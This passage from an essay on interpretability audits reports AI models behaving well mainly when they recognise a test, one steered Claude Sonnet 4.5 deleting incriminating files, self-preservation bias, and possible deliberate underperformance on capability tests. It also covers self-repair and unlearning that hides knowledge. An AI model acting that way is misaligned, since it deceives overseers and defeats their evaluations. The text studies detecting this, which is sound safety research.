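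Ablating the verb groups may simply disturb more of the model. Deng and colleagues had to combine several groups to represent each verb or relation, and some of the relation groups extend over many layers. They also replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction without adding back the error, which may have added to the damage. Passing the same layers' activations through the autoencoder without ablating any features would show how much of the damage comes from the reconstruction.

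The success with country facts also depends partly on discarding features that are active on many texts. In preliminary experiments, ablating those features made the model's output incoherent. They are probably the feature-level counterpart of the shared core. Filtering them out can make a circuit more specific, but the model still needs them to do the task.

The model's mistakes are better evidence than the accuracy figures. Asked for China's capital, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China group ablated, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. It still answered with capitals, but no longer identified the country in the question. When Deng and colleagues ablated one country's group and amplified another's, the model gave the second country's capital, currency or language in 96% of cases. When they used only the most influential feature from each group,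 the figure was 83%, so the information is spread over several features.

### Dividing up the weights

Features describe a model's activations, but an auditor who wants to change the model permanently has to edit its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights into simpler pieces in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Many of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

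Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes another direction to its output. Suppose a piece reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 2). On the input (3, 1), it reads 3 − 1 = 2 and adds 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) to the output. On the input (3, 3), it reads 0 and adds nothing, so ablating it would not change the output for that input. A weight matrix is the sum of many such pieces, plus a small remainder. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate features in superposition.

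Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements.

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The model gives the same output if any combination of the unneeded pieces is fully or partly ablated.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

To decide which pieces are needed, they train another network to give every piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with an importance of 0 should be safe to remove at that token. For the third requirement, an earlier method removed random combinations of unneeded pieces. Their method searches for the combinations that do the most damage, which is a much harder test.

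This test could catch redundant pieces, which a researcher might call unneeded after ablating them one at a time. The output would change when the search removed them together. The method would then have to mark at least one of them as important, although the choice of which one could still be arbitrary.

Dividing up the weights can also help an auditor find a computation that no single attention head carries out, because a piece can span several heads. Removing a piece edits the model itself, whereas a feature exists only in the autoencoder's description of the model. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to rewrite by hand how their model predicts emoticons.

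However, their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Gemma 2 2B. The four requirements also don't guarantee what an auditor needs, because a model could use few pieces on each input but different ones on every addition problem, or use some of the same pieces for every task. Li and Subramani's measures of reuse and specificity could be applied to these pieces, as they were to neurons.

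### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, argues that researchers may not need to untangle the network. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he claims that most neurons already represent one central concept. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, about 90% of the "neuron poles" in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B had a single main job, including those with minor related uses. About 7% combined two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% had no explanation yet. A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since these neurons can output both kinds of value.

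Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it a standard illustration of polysemanticity, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter because almost any two images have something in common, so a good description must also predict when the neuron doesn't respond.

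He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses related to its old ones. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for the "do it yourself" neuron, which a reader can call one job with offshoots if its uses only need to be related, or several jobs if a single description must cover them all.

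The criterion also affects comparisons over time. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase. However, thezvi warns that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the Qwen3 audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper, where he will need to explain exactly how he counts a neuron's jobs.

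If he is right, superposition is a less likely explanation for the overlap between component circuits. The circuits could overlap just because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons with different functions. Li and Subramani's results fit this explanation, since their circuits became much more specific when they divided the blocks into neurons.

### Why a meaning is not a located capability

A neuron with one meaning can still serve many tasks. If the neuron in the image model detects V shapes, the model may use it to recognise cats, cars, foxes and bullet trains. Ablating it could then impair recognition of all four, and an auditor who tested only cats might call it the cat neuron. An auditor could make the same mistake with Jonas and Kording's transistors.

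A capability also usually needs many neurons. Even for one-token tasks, the recurring circuits in Gemma average more than 2,000 neurons, counting only neurons that recur in at least half the prompts. Cammarata says that larger models learn narrower neurons. If so, each neuron in a large model might be easier to describe, but different addition problems might use even more varied sets of neurons, which would make the circuit for addition harder to list. Li and Subramani instead hope that larger models will have more stable circuits, and nobody can tell which is right from models of 4 billion parameters.

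Neurons can also do things in combination that their separate meanings do not suggest. In a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. A list of what each neuron represents is therefore not a full account of what the model can do. Cammarata seems to agree in part, since he expects "deception" to consist of smaller building blocks that researchers will have to discover, rather than a single neuron.

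The unexplained neurons are also a problem for an auditor who wants a complete list. In a hypothetical model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, leaving 2–4% unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. This is many times the size of Gemma's average neuron circuit, so a whole skill could depend on neurons that nobody has explained. Attention heads would also need a separate explanation.

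Feature labels can also be wrong. Deng and colleagues found that none of the features active on prompts about Spain had a published description that mentioned Spain. When they amplified the group of features they had chosen for the verb "sink" and asked for a past tense, the model sometimes answered "sought" or "slid", so the group may have represented words beginning with "s".

A label is more useful to an auditor if it predicts what an ablation will do. To test this, an auditor could select neurons by their labels, write down which tasks should suffer and what mistakes the model should make, and then ablate those neurons. Ablating equally active neurons with other labels would be a suitable control. The China group passed an informal version of this test, because after the ablation the model still named capitals but chose the wrong country. The group for "sink" failed it.

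## Can ablation show that a model lacks an ability?

Auditors sometimes want to use ablation to show that something is absent. They might conclude that a part plays no role because removing it changes nothing, that a model lacks a skill because no search found a circuit for it, or that an edited model lacks a skill because it now fails the test. Each of these inferences can be wrong even if the experiment was done correctly.

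### When removing a part changes nothing

If an auditor removes an attention head and the score stays the same, the model may still have been using that head for the task, because another part may have taken over its role. Researchers call this self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured it in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using the three name movers (the heads that copy the right name to the output) and eight known backups.

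1. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. The backups directly contribute 0.57 to this difference.
2. The researchers set the outputs of the name movers to zero, so the name movers no longer contribute anything.
3. Later heads now read a residual stream that lacks what the name movers wrote. The contribution of the backups rises to 1.68.
4. The logit difference falls only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29.

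All of this happens within one forward pass, without retraining. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. But an auditor who removed only the name movers and saw only the final score would conclude that they hardly matter.

Researchers have known about self-repair since at least 2022, when Wang and colleagues documented the backups. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named a similar phenomenon the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the steps in which the model rescales the stream. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

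The newer contribution of *Conditional Co-Ablation* is a way to find the backups. It removes a known set of heads, then ablates each remaining head in turn and computes

growth = effect of ablating the head after the known set is gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

The invented scores below show why the second ablation helps. Head A normally does the task, B is its backup, and C is irrelevant.

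| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A, B or C alone | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 3 |

Ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish between the three. With A gone, ablating B lowers the score by 3 points and ablating C doesn't change it, so the effect grows by 3 for B and 0 for C. The paper proves that if a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, no score based on its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in that model can distinguish it from an irrelevant part. The method measures an effect by how much all the logits change, giving more weight to tokens that were more probable under the intact model, so it doesn't require the right answer.

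The growth score separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ablating each head alone scored 0.603, and the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. The growth score's ranking was still imperfect, with an average precision of 0.557 (1 would mean that all eight backups came first).

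General disruption doesn't explain this success. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed the matching sets instead of the name movers, they recovered the backups with an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

They also checked that the backups cause the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead held the eight heads with the highest growth scores fixed, it fell by 0.90. Some of the heads that count as errors in the ranking may therefore be undocumented backups.

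The evidence from other cases is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the correlation between a head's growth score and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 tests. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method selected to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, but in only five of those models did it help more than adding the next strongest induction heads.

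An auditor also has to supply the first set of heads, which is hard if ablating heads one at a time has no effect. There are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, which form about 50 million sets of three.

### Parts that do the same job all the time

Redundant parts can hide each other even if none of them changes its behaviour when another fails. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Given two labelled images, it had to label a third image of the same kind as one of them. It did this with 99.99% accuracy using induction heads, which find the matching image and copy its label.

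All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. An auditor might conclude that the network barely needs induction heads.

Singh and colleagues then switched off all but one head in the second layer. The strongest head alone reached about 98%, and some of the others also did well alone. The seven weaker heads together did about as well as the strongest alone. Singh and colleagues warn that removing parts one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss a part that performs a function.

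This kind of redundancy may be common even where a task does not require it. The network still learned the task, though more slowly, when it was trained from scratch with only one head in the second layer. The experiment used a tiny network, and switching off all heads but one in a large model would break the whole model. An auditor could instead switch off all but one head within a group that seem to do the same job, and leave the rest of the model running.

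A total effect of zero can also result from two opposite effects cancelling out, because removing some heads improves performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), for example, raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% by removing heads. An unchanged score therefore shows only that the rest of the model can do the task without the removed part.

### When no circuit turns up

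An auditor who searches for the circuit behind a skill and finds nothing that matters can't conclude that the model lacks the skill. Li and Subramani looked in Gemma 2 2B for features that mattered in at least half of the prompts for the indirect object task, and found 256. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%.

The model evidently has the ability, which depends on features that the search left out. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the highest-scoring 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name about 160,000 to 500 million times less probable.

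They conclude that the 256 shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ between prompts. This makes sense if the model has separate features for different names. A feature that represents "Mary" can't appear in half of the circuits if only 2% of prompts mention Mary, however important it is in those prompts.

A prompt's own set contains several times as many features as the shared set, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features. Ablating a random set of the same size would show how much. Whatever the result, the missing circuit doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because the intact model answers every question correctly.

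How much a failed search should count depends on how often the same search succeeds for skills that the model is known to have. Gemma can do five of Li and Subramani's six tasks, all except Boolean logic. The search found a set of features that mattered for four of those five and missed the indirect object task. Suppose the search detects 80% of the skills a model has and never reports a circuit for one it lacks. If an auditor initially thinks a skill is as likely to be present as absent, then after a failed search

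probability that the skill is present = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

A one-in-six chance is too high to be reassuring about a dangerous skill. The figure is also optimistic, because it comes from five simple tasks with one-token answers. The assumption that the search never finds a circuit for a skill the model lacks is doubtful too, because OLMo-2-1B had consistent "circuits" early in training for tasks it could not yet do.

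To calibrate a search properly, an auditor could run it on many skills that resemble the one in question and that the model is known to have. If the search found nearly all of them, its failure to find the skill in question would be more informative. However, if the model performs well on those skills and fails on the one in question, the auditor has already learned most of this from ordinary tests.

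### Three reasons an edited model can fail

Suppose a model can no longer answer questions about a subject after an ablation. The ablation may have damaged the model generally, so that it can no longer read or write properly. It may have left the knowledge in the model but stopped it from affecting the answer. Or it may have removed the knowledge. Other tests would give different results in each case.

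| Explanation | Other abilities | Recovery with further training |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Also suffer | The ability returns as the model recovers generally |
| Suppressed output | May be intact | The ability returns faster than a model without the knowledge could learn it |
| Removal | May be intact | The ability returns no faster than in a model that never had it |

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. For example, an ablation that removes parts shared by many tasks could damage the whole model and still leave most of the knowledge in place.

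We can look for suppression without retraining by correcting the model's probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of all Spanish words, so that the model gives the right Spanish word a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.0001. Both probabilities are low, but the right word is still ten times as likely as the wrong one. Raising both logits by the same amount makes both words more likely and preserves this ratio. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applies a correction of this kind before measuring how well a model predicts the text it should have forgotten. If the predictions are still poor, the cause is not a general lowering of those words' probabilities.

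### Knowing where to edit

Finding where a fact lies, through ablation or a similar experiment, may not show where to remove it. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which used causal tracing. This method corrupts a prompt, then restores the model's original activations at one place to see whether the right answer returns. The study compared the tracing results for each layer with how well editing that layer changed the fact.

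The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. After accounting for the layer edited, they explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference. An edit may succeed anywhere along the path from the stored fact to the answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) applied a similar idea to removing facts from a model. Methods that trace effects on the output may select the parts that turn a fact into an answer rather than the parts that retrieve it. If a researcher edits only the parts that produce the answer, the fact is still in the residual stream, where something else might use it. The paper therefore hypothesised that edits to the parts that retrieve facts would last better.

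This kind of claim is hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing one attribution method with another doesn't help, because both could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

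They then used existing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, to erase three groups and keep the other three. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that had been given the correct location. But its edits barely targeted the right weights. The probability that a weight in the right region showed more sign of the edit than a weight elsewhere was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. For the method given the location, it was 0.915, as expected.

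Next, the researchers trained the edited models to answer questions about other invented people, and counted how many details about the 100 supposedly forgotten people came back. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose a location before editing, recovered large portions of the email addresses. Models edited with SimNPO recovered fewer, and those edited with the method that was given the location recovered the fewest. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even though the edit largely missed where the information was stored.

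Precise edits do not always make removal more lasting. For numerical details, SimNPO withstood the extra training as well as the method that was given the location. Boglioni and colleagues also deliberately confined each fact to chosen weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may spread their knowledge more widely. Their results show that location can matter when knowledge has a definite location.

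### What comes back after retraining

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that removed knowledge often returns. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the target questions to below 40% (guessing gives 35%). After the models were trained for one pass on related but different data, accuracy exceeded 45% for most of these methods, and after five passes it was about 50%. The paper's method kept it below 40%. The researchers infer that the other methods had masked the knowledge without erasing it.

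However, the training also improved accuracy on questions the models were supposed to retain, so part of the recovery could be repair of general damage. This result alone can't show how large that part was.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how erased knowledge can return when a model is trained on unrelated data. It compared the direction in which this training moved the weights with the direction that would undo the erasure. The two were almost parallel, so the training had mostly reversed the erasure. This suggests that the erasure had left something in the model that training could restore.

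How much of the removed material a model recovers depends on the data used to retrain it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found some recovery with every set of harmless training data it tried, and more when the data overlapped with the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a similar format can matter more than a similar topic. An auditor who retrains a model on one dataset and sees no recovery has therefore shown little about what would happen with other datasets.

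Recovery can also make an ability seem to have survived an edit when it didn't. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that the retraining may itself teach the model the answers. If an auditor trains an edited model on chemistry and it then answers chemistry questions, the auditor can't tell from this whether the knowledge survived the edit or came from the retraining.

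One remedy is to retrain the model on some of the removed material and test it on the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on 10% or 30% of the removed examples. These examples do not contain the answers to the test questions, so a large improvement suggests that the model still had those answers. This works best for separate facts. For a general skill such as addition, training on some examples should improve performance on the rest even if the model never had the skill.

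Ablation experiments need a separate control for general damage. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text, and then trained it on ordinary text for only 200 steps. After subtracting the improvement that the same training gave the intact model, the paper found that the damaged model had recovered 60% of its loss in one version of the experiment and 48% in a version that skipped more layers. Brief training can therefore undo much of the damage from a large ablation. If a skill disappears after an ablation and returns after brief training of this kind, the model may have kept the skill but been too damaged to use it.

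### A closer approach to removal

The most convincing test compares the edited model with one that never learned the material. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology before training, rather than looking for the biology parts afterwards. They also treated three groups of articles differently.

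1. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
3. All remaining articles could change any part of the model.

After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. They then trained the model again on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted how many steps it needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model that had learned from every article. They ran the same retraining test on models that had never seen the biology articles, and on a model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU, a common unlearning method.

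| Model | Steps to reach the ordinary model's level | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Never saw biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Reserved parts ablated | 350 | 92 million |
| Never saw articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model needed about a seventh as much training as the most strictly filtered model, so it had evidently kept much of its knowledge of biology. The ablated model had no such advantage, so by this measure it retained no more of that knowledge than if it had never been trained on the subject.

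A damaged model might also relearn slowly just because it learns everything slowly, and the ablated model was slightly worse than the filtered models at predicting general text. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training some filtered models early, when they predicted general text as poorly as the ablated model, and taught them biology too. In the later stages of relearning, the ablated model improved at about the same rate as the comparison model that had never seen the biology articles. The ablated model was also worse at predicting a wide range of words in biology articles, so a few extreme errors did not account for the result.

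This is good evidence of removal, but it applies only to a small model and to predicting text. Shilov and colleagues did not test dangerous skills, and they say their measure may not reflect performance on practical tasks. Their model was also trained from the start to work without the reserved parts, whereas an auditor who receives a finished model has to ablate parts that the rest of the model may depend on.

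How a model organises its knowledge also affects how cleanly that knowledge can be removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and the same three unlearning methods on different models. The methods removed the target knowledge with less harm to other knowledge when the model kept the two more separate.

### What would support an absence claim

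An auditor would have a reasonable case that an ablation removed an ability if the edited model consistently failed at it but performed normally on tasks that need similar reading, reasoning and writing. The failure should persist after the auditor corrects for any general tendency to avoid the relevant words. Brief training on other material should not bring the ability back, and teaching it again should take about as long as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

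The last comparison will often be impossible, because nobody trains a second frontier model without one skill to provide a control. Testing a pair of smaller models could show whether the removal method works in principle, but not whether it worked on the frontier model. Without a control, an auditor can still report how much retraining the edited model went through without regaining the skill, and on what data.

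Ablation can add to the case that a model lacks an ability. If a developer has disabled a set of heads, an auditor can look for backups by ablating other heads in the edited model and checking whether any remaining ability depends on them. Because of the floor effect, this works only if the edited model still succeeds occasionally.

Behavioural tests remain necessary because a claim that a model lacks an ability is about what the model can do. In the indirect object case, any ordinary test would have shown that Gemma had the ability, while the ablation suggested that nothing important had been found. Behavioural tests also include contributions from parts of the model that no researcher has examined. Removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this limitation with data filtering. An auditor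 concerned about a harmful task has to test the model on that task, with the documents and tools it will have when deployed.

But the same tests can't distinguish suppression from removal, as the results for SimNPO show. An auditor with only behavioural evidence can report that the model failed under the conditions tested. To say that the ability is gone, the auditor also needs evidence about what remains inside the model or how easily the ability returns.

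The claim may also expire when the developer changes the model. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) sets out a way to check this for parameters found by ablation. It locates the parameters that support an ability such as coding, optimises the model further, and ablates the same parameters again. It then measures

retention = accuracy after ablation ÷ accuracy before ablation

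Low retention in the optimised model means that the ability still depends on the original parameters, while high retention means that ablating them no longer removes it. The researchers also repeat the search in the optimised model, then separately ablate the parameters found both before and after optimisation, those found only before, and those found only after. An auditor could use the same procedure after an update to check whether disabling the old parameters would still disable the ability.

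## How do audits use internal interventions, and what should an ablation report contain?

Published audits have begun to intervene inside the model, but mainly to check whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine. They usually change directions in the residual stream rather than attention heads or MLP blocks. The same problems arise, because the auditor still has to work out why the intervention changed the model's behaviour.

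### Does the model behave well only because it is being tested?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report on a 2025 model, gives a detailed example. In one evaluation, the model faced 100 invented situations in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself, and it never did. But in over 80% of cases it remarked that it might be in a test, so it might behave worse if it believed the situation was real. Anthropic investigated this possibility as follows.

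1. Find directions related to being tested. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of prompts. For example, take the model's activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtract its activation on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".
2. Steer the model away from one of these directions while it answers.
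3. Do the same with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.
4. Discard garbled answers, then count how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves.

Steering of this kind is cruder than ablating a feature, which removes only as much of the feature as is present. Steering can push the residual stream past the point where the feature is absent, to values the model rarely produces. Anthropic chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for a large effect that did not noticeably degrade the answers.

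| Evaluation | Intact model mentions a test | Intact model misbehaves | Highest rate of misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering away from the random features reduced mentions of a test less and never led to misbehaviour, which is evidence that not every strong disturbance would have the same effect. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. However, even the highest rate of misbehaviour in the main evaluation was below the roughly 11% for Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, without steering.

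This seems a fair reading, but the effect was small. Most directions produced misbehaviour in 1–5% of cases or none. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic suggests the steering may have damaged its reasoning. Discarding garbled answers would not catch a model that writes fluently but reasons badly, so scores on ordinary reasoning tasks under the same steering would have helped to detect such damage.

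### How strict were the controls?

The ten random features are a useful but limited control. Even if the chosen direction has a larger effect than all ten, a test that ranks it among them cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The random features also match the chosen features in length, but not necessarily the directions computed from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of those directions.

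Equal length may not be the right standard, since two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. A direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, computed from the average difference between paired examples, raised their score by 4.23. The table compares this with three kinds of control, each with 320 directions.

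| Control directions | Effect that only 5% of controls exceed | Controls with a larger effect than the real direction | Controls pointing roughly the same way as the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt from the same pairs, with random pairs reversed | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

"Roughly the same way" means a cosine of at least 0.5, where 1 is the same direction. An auditor who compared the real direction only with random ones would conclude that it was far more effective than its controls. But it barely beats the rebuilt directions, and it narrowly failed the test that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

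That failure doesn't show that the direction is unspecific either, because reversing some pairs can leave the original direction almost intact. If three pairs all differ by the same vector d, reversing one gives d + d − d = d, so after averaging and rescaling the control is identical to the original. All four controls that beat the real direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8. Random sets of attention heads have a similar problem if they can include heads from the circuit itself. An auditor therefore has to report how closely each control resembles the direction or set of heads being tested.

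Intervening on directions for other plausible concepts would be a useful further control. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and found that the model became more aware of being evaluated. Features related to sycophancy had a similar effect. Testing only the scheming features might have led a researcher to report a special link between scheming and awareness of being evaluated.

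### Other cases, and one that seems to be missing

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a research paper rather than an audit, used a similar intervention to check its measurements. The researchers ablated a direction for evaluation awareness because models might hide a self-preservation bias when they recognise a test. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, the ablation hardly changed the measured bias. Steering the model to be more aware of evaluation lowered the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, so the direction could affect the result.

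The paper takes the fact that ablation produced no increase as evidence that the model was not hiding the bias. But words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8% of outputs before ablation, so there may have been little awareness to remove. The intervention was also not feasible on Claude 4.5 Haiku or DeepSeek-R1, so their results remained ambiguous.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, after a probe suggested that the model recognised 8% to 17% of its tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

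All of these cases concern what a model tends to do or whether it recognises a test. Anthropic separately assessed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do, using behavioural tests it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below a set target on these tests, Anthropic judges that it lacks the capability in question.

No published audit appears to base a capability claim on ablating attention heads or MLP blocks. This finding is tentative because the search was narrow, and reports by other developers or evaluators may contain an example.

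### What the rules require

Current audit rules do not seem to require evidence from inside a model. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, but no interpretability methods. The code does commit developers to giving evaluators access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", which would let them run ablations. Developers should also test safety measures against attacks such as fine-tuning. In Illinois, SB 315 will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with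 SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These could include data from inside a model, but a compliance audit does not in itself require such data.

### How much weight can internal evidence carry?

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommends that white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, become a standard part of safety evaluations before release. It also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that testers would also need to see the model act in realistic, high-stakes settings.

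Internal evidence is most valuable when behaviour can't settle the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable, and more tests of the same kind would hardly have helped. But the paper also cites Devbunova's warning that a probe for evaluation awareness may be responding to the format of the prompts. Devbunova recommends using several complementary measurements.

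According to the post *Balancing rigor and utility*, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind favours the more practical approach of judging a method by whether it helps with safety-related tasks, even if researchers have not reverse-engineered the model. The post broadly agrees, but objects that the team does not explain how researchers would notice if success on those tasks stopped being a good guide to safety.

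The post also calls the 8% rate of misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 more believable than the original 0%. The experiment doesn't support this, because 8–9% was the highest rate for any direction and some left it at zero. Suppressing awareness showed that misbehaviour could increase, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to treat internal evidence as a supplement at most. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and attempts to use the maps in practice, such as to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods. These results should make auditors cautious about features in particular. They are weaker evidence against interventions, because the auditor can check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

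Internal interventions are better at refuting the claim that a model lacks an ability than at supporting it. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill, and suppressing its awareness of being tested raises the score to 60%. This would be strong evidence that the model had been underperforming, because disturbing a model rarely makes it more capable. The evidence would still be the model's score on a behavioural test. If the score stayed at 20%, the model might lack the skill, or the auditor might have suppressed the wrong direction.

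### What an ablation report should contain

Each item in the table guards against a fault that researchers have found in real experiments.

| What to report | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The parts ablated, the value that replaced their output, results with a second value, and a check that the code ablates the intended parts | The substitute value or a coding mistake caused the damage |
| Damage to other tasks that the model does well, including tasks with the same format and on related subjects | Many tasks need these parts |
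| Damage to the task from ablating the parts selected for other tasks | The task is easily damaged, whichever important parts are removed |
| The range of damage from many random sets, matched for number, type and layer | Any similar set would have done as much harm |
| Results on prompts that played no role in selecting the parts | The parts looked important only on the original prompts |
| A graded score, such as log-probability, alongside accuracy | Accuracy hides damage, or is already too low to fall further |
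| The parts that a second attribution method selects, and the damage from ablating them | The list depends on the method |
| Damage from ablating likely backups as well | Other parts take over the work |
| Scores after retraining, compared with the same training on the intact model | The ablation disabled the ability without removing it |

The list of other tasks deserves the most thought. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering against an undesirable trait after training removed the trait but also made the model less intelligent. An auditor who measured only the trait would have missed this. A report should also give the damage to each task, not just the average.

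Auditors should decide before the experiment what result would count as specific and how many random sets they need. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 controls of each kind and found that no result could pass their test. They required a corrected p-value below 0.01, but with three kinds of control the smallest possible value was 3 × 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.03. They then ran a synthetic test of statistical power and found that they needed at least 299. They also kept every failed or abandoned run in the record, so readers can see how many attempts preceded a positive result.

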